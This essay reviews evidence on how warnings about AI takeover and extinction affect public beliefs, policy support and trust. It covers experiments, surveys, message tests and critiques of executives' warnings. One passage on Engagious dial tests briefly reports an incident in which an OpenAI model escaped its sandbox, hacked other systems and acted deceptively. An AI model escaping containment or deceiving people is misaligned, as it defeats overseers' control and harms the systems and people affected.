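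Much of this research is about health, so it is quite uncertain whether the findings apply to AI risk. Even in health, people change their beliefs more readily than their behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 studies and reports larger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the 54 measured behavior, and it found that a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

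*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* finds that fear in experiments is about as intense as fear during events such as wars and hurricanes. It concludes that the pattern in earlier research, where more threat means more persuasion, is probably accurate. This addresses the concern that experiments can't tell us much about a message as frightening as human extinction, because ethics committees won't let researchers terrify anyone. I am wary of the comparison, though, because a volunteer who gives the highest fear rating after reading a leaflet may not mean the same thing by it as a person in a hurricane.

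Anger is a stronger reason for caution. People sometimes resist a message because they feel pushed, a response called reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports that people who felt angrier at a message were less persuaded by it (r = −0.23), as were people who had more negative thoughts about it (r = −0.18). These correlations don't prove that anger made the messages less persuasive, since some of the angry people presumably disagreed before they started reading.

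### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles about AI

An unpublished master's dissertation at the University of Oxford applied these ideas to existential risk from AI. The author randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and moved to hope.

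The "hope" here was about solving the problem, so the experiment tests whether efficacy changes the effect of a warning. It doesn't show how people respond when a writer presents AI's benefits, such as curing diseases, alongside its dangers.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the fearful article's readers chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share choosing "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were equal in size, with about 300 people each, the 9% and 2% represent about 27 and 6 people, and the difference of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points. Readers found the fearful article the least credible of the three, which reduced its effect.

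Participants then said whether they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three reading groups than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work. People who thought so were more likely to support the agency, as were people who felt afraid.

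Fear had a clearer advantage on a six-month pause in some AI development, where the fearful article increased support the most. Frightened readers were more likely to want a pause, and hopeful readers were less likely to. Perhaps people see a pause as an emergency measure that makes sense only if they are alarmed, while a permanent agency makes sense to them only if they expect it to achieve something. Campaigners who want both may find that the feelings that help one proposal hurt the other.

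The fearful and hopeful articles each made people somewhat more inclined to look for further information and to talk about AI risks in the next six months. The mixed article did not outperform them on any of these measures. This result does not support the idea that presenting dangers and benefits together combines the advantages of each, although a single mixed article is a weak test.

The study's main weakness is that the author wrote only one article for each tone, so the three articles may differ in ways unrelated to fear or hope, such as vividness. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risks. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims increased it more than those built on statistics, and readers found them more vivid.

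The evidence that emotions explain the effects is even weaker than the comparisons between articles, because a computer assigned the articles but not the readers' emotions. People who were frightened by the article may already have been worried about AI and wanted a pause before they took part. The author also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. I would trust the finding that the fearful article raised perceived risk, treat the finding about the pause as promising, and regard the rest as ideas for a better study.

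### An evening at Harvard

About 180 people came to the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, a Science Book Talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares gave his short talk, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

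People answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 129 people completed the first survey and 113 the second, and that Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across both. The table groups those 89 by how much they said they had already heard about the argument. I converted the published percentages into numbers of people.

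| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

People at the event answered by choosing one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares replaced each answer with the middle of its range and averaged the results. A person who moved from 40–60% to 60–80% counts as having gone from 50% to 70%, a rise of 20 points. If nine of the 15 people who knew a little made that move and the other six didn't change their answers, the group's average would rise by 180/15, or 12 points, which is the figure in the table.

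Measuring estimates in ranges can exaggerate or miss a change. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, while someone who went from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged. But a few people clearly moved a long way. The 31 people with moderate familiarity gained about 310 points in total, although only 12 of them went up. If each of the 12 had moved up just one range, they would have added at most 240 points, so some must have moved up two or more.

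The ranges affect the median even more. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. When answers come in ranges, the median can't move by six points, because it stays the same until the middle respondent changes range and then jumps.

Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction also rose, from an already high 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Average confidence rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had known a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. I don't think it shows much, since a skilled speaker with a bad argument would also leave newcomers surer of themselves.

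### Could something other than the arguments explain the shift?

Random changes are unlikely to explain the newcomers' shift. If each of the nine who changed their answers had been as likely to go down as up, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. The chance of both experts who changed their answers going down would be 1 in 4, so the apparent reversal among experts could well be luck. Kestin and Soares also call that evidence weak. They suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections, which is plausible but based on only two people.

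A bigger worry than random movement is that people may have given the answer they thought was expected. As in the Existential Risk Observatory's study, they saw the same question again right after a warning. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. A comparison group that heard a talk on another subject wouldn't have felt the same pressure, so it couldn't separate the effect of pressure from that of persuasion. The best control would be a talk by an equally able speaker who thinks the risk is low.

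The audience was also self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those in the analysis agreed with the sentence on extinction, compared with 70% of 1,001 voters in a July 2023 national poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI had advanced since those surveys, but a gap of more than 50 points at the same university suggests that the event attracted people who were already worried.

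The analysis also leaves out half of the audience, some of whom may have skipped the second survey because the talk had little effect on them. If none of these 91 or so people changed their minds, the average shift for the whole audience was about 3 points instead of 6.

Kestin and Soares were measuring their own success, but to their credit, they published the full questions and listed most of these weaknesses themselves. They don't discuss the fact that people rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might decide afterward that they had known only "a little", which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they are.

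Despite all this, I think the event probably did raise some people's estimates. The pattern fits the weak before-and-after studies of articles and videos, and the randomised headline experiments point the same way, though only slightly. Kestin raised objections and Soares answered them, which made the evening a refutational message, the type O'Keefe's meta-analysis found most persuasive. But we can't tell whether the objections helped, because nobody heard Soares without Kestin. To test this, a researcher could show one random group the recorded talk alone and another the talk with the conversation, then ask both again a month later.

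A public deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly, would go further. Organisers choose the members at random, and the members question experts who disagree and talk among themselves, often over several days, before making recommendations. Random selection would avoid a self-selected audience like Harvard's, and members would have time to weigh the cures that AI might bring against the chance of losing control of it. Taking part might also affect how powerless people feel. Cave and colleagues cite research suggesting that people would be more willing to support uses of AI if they had more say over them.

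### Do warnings distress people?

An accurate warning can still make people miserable. In the British survey, some people expressed unease about AI even though they had been given no warning. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 7.7% of those who answered expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

A survey of 300 adults in Saudi Arabia, conducted between July and December 2023, appears to show a much worse reaction. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) used a standard questionnaire on existential anxiety, which covers fears about death, fate, guilt and a meaningless life, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. They report that 96% of participants had anxiety about death and 93% about meaninglessness.

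These numbers are not believable as a measure of distress about AI. The questionnaire has two statements about death. Of the 300 participants, 271 agreed that they often think about death and that it makes them anxious, while 115 agreed that they are not anxious about death because they are prepared for it. At least 86 people must therefore have agreed with both. The scoring adds to the problem because it seems to count a person as anxious about death if either answer indicates anxiety.

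The link to AI is doubtful too. Nearly half of the participants said they had not heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how these could have made almost everyone afraid of dying. Perhaps people skipped over the added words and answered about life in general. Alkhalifah and colleagues did not give a comparison group the questionnaire without those words, which would have shown whether mentioning AI changed the answers. They also recruited through social media and excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, the people a frightening message might hurt most.

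Better evidence suggests that most people have milder feelings. Rethink Priorities found that in 2023, nearly three-quarters of American adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. A small number may still have been losing sleep over AI, and fewer people had heard the warnings then. The Oxford dissertation measured only the fear that readers recalled just after finishing an article, and the Harvard survey did not measure feelings. To find out whether warnings do lasting harm, researchers would have to give people a proper anxiety questionnaire before a warning and again some weeks later, and compare them with a control group. The study would also have to include people who were already anxious.

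## Do takeover warnings win more support for policy than warnings about jobs and children?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Americans in an October 2025 message test found warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about existential risk. It is harder to say whether warnings about jobs and children also do more to change policy, because people can like a message, support the policy it recommends and still do nothing.

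In the invented state with the licensing bill, 600 of 1,000 adults might tell a pollster that they favour it. Perhaps 60 of them care enough for the bill to affect their vote, and ten phone their legislator. A warning could raise the number in favour to 650 without changing the other two numbers. A legislator deciding whether to offend a large industry will probably pay more attention to the people who would vote on the issue or phone than to the total in favour.

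### Most Americans agreed with the 2023 statement

Most US adults supported the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction soon after it was published. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated from its June 2023 survey that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It also estimated that 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. A majority of every age group supported it, though people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree.

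Many who disagreed thought other problems mattered more. Some objected to the comparison because they considered nuclear war and pandemics more serious or urgent than AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Someone who makes these objections might still want companies to test their AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Other people did not believe AI would cause extinction, or thought it was too early to worry. Few dismissed the danger as science fiction.

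The survey is more than three years old, but like The Argument's 2026 poll of voters, it clearly shows wide agreement with little urgency, since most adults worried little about AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to act on it.

### Why might warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people?

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI. They and two co-authors wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to explain why warnings of human extinction from AI had not produced a mass movement. All four accept that AI could cause extinction and want laws to prevent it, so their disagreement with people who give these warnings is about tactics.

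They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens to it. The technology industry has both a powerful lobby and a sympathetic US administration, so campaigners need many more people to care about AI. Trippenbach and his co-authors think warnings of extinction can't achieve this, for three psychological reasons.

One reason takeover warnings might win less support is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, which people cope with by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may play the reminder down or reject it. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will catch people's attention, but most will dismiss it.

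Most people also greatly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development depend on this kind of growth, so they can feel unrealistic even to readers who can't find a flaw in them.

The last reason is the self-reference effect, the tendency of people to engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so it is much harder to imagine than losing a job or a child. Films have made the idea familiar but have also made it look like fiction.

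Trippenbach and colleagues support this with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. In August 2025 the press reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers concede that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

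### Do people shut out reminders of death?

The claim about death rests on research on other subjects, including studies of how patients with advanced cancer talk about dying and of how reminders of death change people's feelings about brands. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of this research "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. The cases also differ, since a patient with advanced cancer may have no way to avoid death, while a warning about AI usually comes with a proposal for preventing the disaster.

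Studies of actual AI warnings show little sign that people shut them out. On average, the newcomers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and the people who read the fearful article in the Oxford dissertation raised their estimates of the risk. Noah Wilson ran a small pilot study in which people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, so the pilot is weak evidence by itself.

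However, everyone in these studies had agreed to read or listen. Many people could be avoiding the subject, for example by scrolling past headlines about extinction, and none of these studies would detect that.

Some of the evidence that Trippenbach and colleagues present doesn't fit well with their claim about death. A teenager's suicide drew far more searches than any warning of extinction had, and in their message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about existential risk. If people were simply turning away from death, both topics, suicide and weapons of mass destruction, should have done poorly.

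The researchers discuss a similar problem in a footnote. One of their examples of successful communication is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, even though its subject is mass death. They answer that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of their own cities. This may well be right, but it would mean that the trouble with AI takeover is its lack of precedent, and that the fear of death explains much less.

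The evidence for exponential growth bias is stronger. Experiments have found it even in highly educated people who know about the bias. The public also expects slower AI progress than experts do, but still gives higher estimates of the danger.

The self-reference effect is the most convincing of the three explanations. It fits the earlier finding that stories about identifiable victims raise concern about AI more than statistics do. But it is as much a reason to write about takeover more personally as to change the subject. A novelist could describe a takeover through one family that readers could relate to.

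### The message test

The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

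There were 15,945 questions with four messages each, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. A message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst. For example, a message that people picked as best 35% of the time and as worst 15% of the time would score +20. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best 25% of the time and as worst 25% of the time, for a score of zero.

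The table lists the results that Trippenbach and colleagues report for each theme.

| Theme | Overall result | Notable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strongest among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | Strongest among people aged 65 and over; women also responded more than men |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
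| Inequality | Tended to be among the least persuasive | Strongest theme among those aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Tended to be among the least persuasive | People aged 35 to 44 were more receptive |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24 |

In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though the youngest adults preferred it to two other themes. These results are less uniform than the researchers suggest in their abstract, where they write that existential risk did worst "across all demographics".

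With more than a thousand respondents, chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between messages. The choice of messages is a bigger problem, because each theme had only three. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero and placed near the middle rather than towards the bottom. Existential risk might also have suffered from its wording, although the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

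The scores are also only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act, and jobs could have come first without moving anyone. The results also depend on which themes were tested. When Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 concerns about AI, the highest rated were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which was among the six themes.

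The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but their test measured only which messages people found compelling. Their focus groups give reason to doubt that a compelling message leads to action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. The theme that won the message test may therefore be a poor one for getting people to contact their representative.

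### What worried people in five countries

The case for talking about jobs and relationships rests partly on the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, but many thought it would affect things they already cared about. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. About two-thirds of parents would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the existing rules by three to one.

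Concern about takeover is about as common as concern about jobs and relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite other polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. People put the closer harms ahead of takeover when they have to choose, as they did in the message test.

Seismic Foundation also concluded that five groups of people were close to taking civic action on AI. Its researchers asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then used a statistical model to sort them into 20 groups with similar answers. From these, the researchers picked five groups whose members were unusually worried about some aspect of AI, or about their own jobs, and unusually likely to take civic action. Since the groups were selected partly for their activism, we would expect them to seem ready to act. The survey doesn't show that a message about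 jobs would get them to act on AI.

One of the groups, the "World Guardians", represents an estimated 31.2 million people who vote and sign petitions more than most. Of these, 57% worried about AI making decisions in war, 54% about it doing so in politics, and 49% about it replacing relationships. They seem open to a message about control, which is much closer to takeover than a message about chatbots and children.

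Some other answers in the survey suggest that many people had not thought much about AI's larger dangers. Respondents expected AI to help most with biosecurity and preventing pandemics, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. A campaigner who warns that terrorists could use AI to design a virus would contradict what many of them expect.

More recent surveys support the emphasis on jobs. Futurion (2026) repeated the study in Sweden and found Swedes more negative about AI than people in the other five countries. They were most pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment. In the United States, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. The firm thinks voters see AI and the cost of living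 as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. Trippenbach and colleagues had reached a similar view from their survey, in which poorer people were more worried about AI than richer ones.

AI may also be rising among the public's concerns. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. This doesn't contradict the low ranking in 2025, because the countries were different and people are more likely to name a new technology when asked about the next five years. The result also doesn't show whether people were concerned about jobs, takeover or something else.

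### Leading from present harms to takeover

Campaigners can combine themes. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American opinion research firm Engagious, describes a script that began with familiar problems and ended with catastrophe. The firm tested it on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the readings from moment to moment, so researchers can find the sentence where approval dropped. In a focus group, a moderator can then ask people why.

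Focus groups are a good way to discover a confusing phrase or an unexpected objection, but not to estimate what share of the country agrees. If each of the four groups had ten people, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 points across all 40 people and about 30 points within one group, even if they had been a random sample. People in a focus group also influence one another. The summary from Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't check its judgement that there was a "sizable persuasive effect".

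The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

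Engagious recommends a version of the script with four steps. The first covers current problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and the second is the Hugging Face story. The third covers future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. The fourth covers proposed laws.

Engagious had expected that starting with present harms would make people more willing to believe in later ones, but it had not foreseen that they would also need a real example. The summary describes no script that opened with takeover, so the tests can't show that the order helped. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

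If the Hugging Face story did make the difference, the result counts against the theory about death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. But the conservatives in July had engaged with it enough to find it implausible, and a true story apparently changed that. Many of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement had raised similar doubts. Evidence can answer the objection that AI isn't dangerous yet, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who refuses to think about the subject.

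### Which policies need a takeover warning?

In the first round of dial tests, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script called for:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
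- more say for citizens over data centres.

Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

A takeover warning may add little support for policies like these, because people who don't believe it want the policies anyway. It could add more support for a pause. In the Oxford dissertation, support for a pause depended more on fear than support for a regulatory agency did. A ban on superintelligence would presumably also be hard to justify to someone who worries only about jobs.

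Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigns about more immediate harms could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. A law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. These measures would also help with more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a lasting environmental agenda.

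They don't claim that it would happen automatically. Legislators might respond to the suicides with age limits or parental controls and declare the problem solved. Testing how a chatbot treats unhappy teenagers is also very different from testing whether a system would resist being switched off. The message test can't show whether the closer harms will lead to useful laws, which will depend on who writes them.

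### Does support turn into action?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came much closer to measuring action. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy were randomly assigned to read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

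Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The table lists each statement's effect in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
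| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The warning about jobs increased demand for policy without making people noticeably more willing to sign a petition. The margin of error for these effects was about 2.5 points, so the sample was easily large enough to detect a 6.7-point increase in willingness. Perhaps people who are anxious about jobs want politicians to deal with the problem and don't see what a petition would add.

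Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements, not for the pessimistic one. The balanced statement, which is most relevant to anyone planning to present AI's benefits alongside its dangers, increased support for intervention but reduced the number of potential signatures.

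Willingness to sign the petition was a poor guide to signing. Across the whole sample, nearly 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did, or one in 14 of those who had said so. Part of the reason may be that the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey. Signing also meant visiting another website and supporting the petition publicly, though anyone who wants to influence a legislature has to ask for at least that much. The researchers could not trace signatures back to the statements people had read, so they don't know which statement produced the most.

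In this experiment, a warning about jobs, the winning theme in the message test, did not increase people's willingness to sign when researchers asked. The experiment did not include a warning about takeover, so it doesn't show that one would have worked better. A warning about children might also have done better than the jobs warning, since the focus groups in the message test reacted to that subject with more emotion.

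The effect on policy views did not last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 people again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, which may have made people forget a short statement about AI. But a bill often takes longer than two months to pass, and other major news usually comes out during that time.

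## Who is believed, and what do warnings do to trust?

Most experiments on AI warnings test the wording much more than the speaker. In ordinary life the speaker is hard to ignore, because the best-known warnings have come from people who run AI companies or work for them. Americans mostly distrust the leaders of these companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% "not so much", 21% some and 3% a lot.

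Many people who distrust these leaders share a fear that some of the leaders express. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in company leaders. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults hold both views. They may have picked up the fear from scientists, films or news about rogue AI agents rather than from the leaders.

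People may trust governments no more than companies on AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 3.09 for governments' part in AI and 3.42 for companies' part, both below the midpoint of 4. Yet people leaned towards agreeing that governments have the power to enforce rules on AI development (4.79), so they may doubt the government's motives or skill more than its power. In a 2026 Engagious focus group, a liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

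### AI scientists seem competent but less trustworthy

Scientists might be more convincing than executives or politicians. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed Americans about AI scientists in February 2024 (1,555 adults) and February 2025 (1,716 adults). Respondents rated AI scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5 on 13 statements covering credibility, prudence, bias, self-correction and benefit. A separate survey in November 2023 covered climate scientists. The table shows the average 2025 scores for AI scientists and scientists in general on seven of the statements. Higher scores are more favourable.

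| Quality | Statement, in brief | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility | Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Credibility | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Bias | Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Self-correction | Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
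| Benefit | Their work benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Americans rate AI scientists slightly below other scientists on competence (by 0.26 points) but well below them on trustworthiness (by 0.59). To believe a scientist's warning about takeover, people need to think the scientist both understands the systems and is being honest, and Americans have more doubts about the honesty.

AI scientists score lowest on avoiding unintended consequences. A scientist who warns of takeover is claiming that developers may produce something they didn't intend, so a listener who found the warning convincing would have good reason to rate AI scientists lower on this. A drop in the score could therefore mean that people believed the scientists.

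Americans' overall ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, so they weren't steadily losing faith in them over that year. But the first ratings were collected nine months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, too late to show what effect the warnings of 2023 had. The term "AI scientist" also covers both university professors and OpenAI employees, whom people might trust very differently.

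On a common scale from 0 to 100, trust is 64 for scientists in general, 49 for AI scientists, 40 for AI companies and 35 for governments. The comparison is rough because the last two figures come from the 2023 survey, which used different questions, so only the large gaps mean much. Still, a scientist without ties to an AI company seems likely to start with an advantage.

### Is a company leader's warning a confession or an advertisement?

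When the head of an AI company warns that AI could end humanity, people could reasonably believe the warning or distrust it. A car maker that admits its brakes fail is probably telling the truth, since the admission will reduce its sales. But a warning about AI also implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, which might attract investors, and it might lead to laws that suit the company.

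The disagreement depends on how often executives who see no danger would warn of it anyway. Suppose that 100 of 200 chief executives believe AI could take over, and that 60 of those believers warn the public. If warnings are bad for business, perhaps only 10 of the 100 nonbelievers also give them, so 60 of the 70 executives who warn (86%) are sincere. If warnings are good for business, perhaps 50 nonbelievers give them, so only 60 of 110 (55%) are sincere, and a warning is almost no evidence of what an executive believes. Even a sincere executive could be wrong about the danger.

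Several critics think warnings about AI are often insincere or self-serving. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology able to destroy everyone also looks like it deserves a massive share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. Critics made the same charge against the 2023 statement within days, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

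Other critics think the companies want regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Dario Amodei of this, pointing out that the safety measures he proposes include restrictions on open-source AI, which would hurt Anthropic's competitors. It compares this to drug companies designing approval rules so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that political groups with money from Meta and OpenAI also accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Anthropic answers that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

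The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the warnings are dreadful advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026), he imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owner, and admitting to a 2% to 25% chance that it will destroy the human race. Smith would show him out and call the FBI. He wasn't writing to defend the executives, but if ordinary customers react as he would, a warning hurts the company that gives it.

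The most detailed case against the marketing theory is Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024. If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect the heads of the largest technology companies to encourage it. Most played it down instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, meaning to reassure, compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

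Leaders who had warned about AI also became more optimistic as their companies grew. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and an essay he published the next year didn't mention extinction at all. Obsolete attributes this change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators.

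This is good evidence against an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence about young companies. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and gains little from sounding dangerous, while a start-up with no product has to persuade investors and engineers that its work will matter more than anything else. The founders may have stopped warning because they no longer needed to. The regulatory version of the charge could explain why Anthropic warns, but it doesn't fit OpenAI well, since OpenAI opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill and its money now supports some of the people accusing Anthropic.

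A leader can also sincerely believe a warning and benefit from giving it. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* argues that honesty about a product's dangers is good marketing because it makes the seller seem truthful. Its example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. The delay made people more curious about the company, and no disaster followed when the model was later released. O'Keefe's meta-analysis supports part of this argument. It found that admitting a weakness made advertisements more credible, but not more persuasive.

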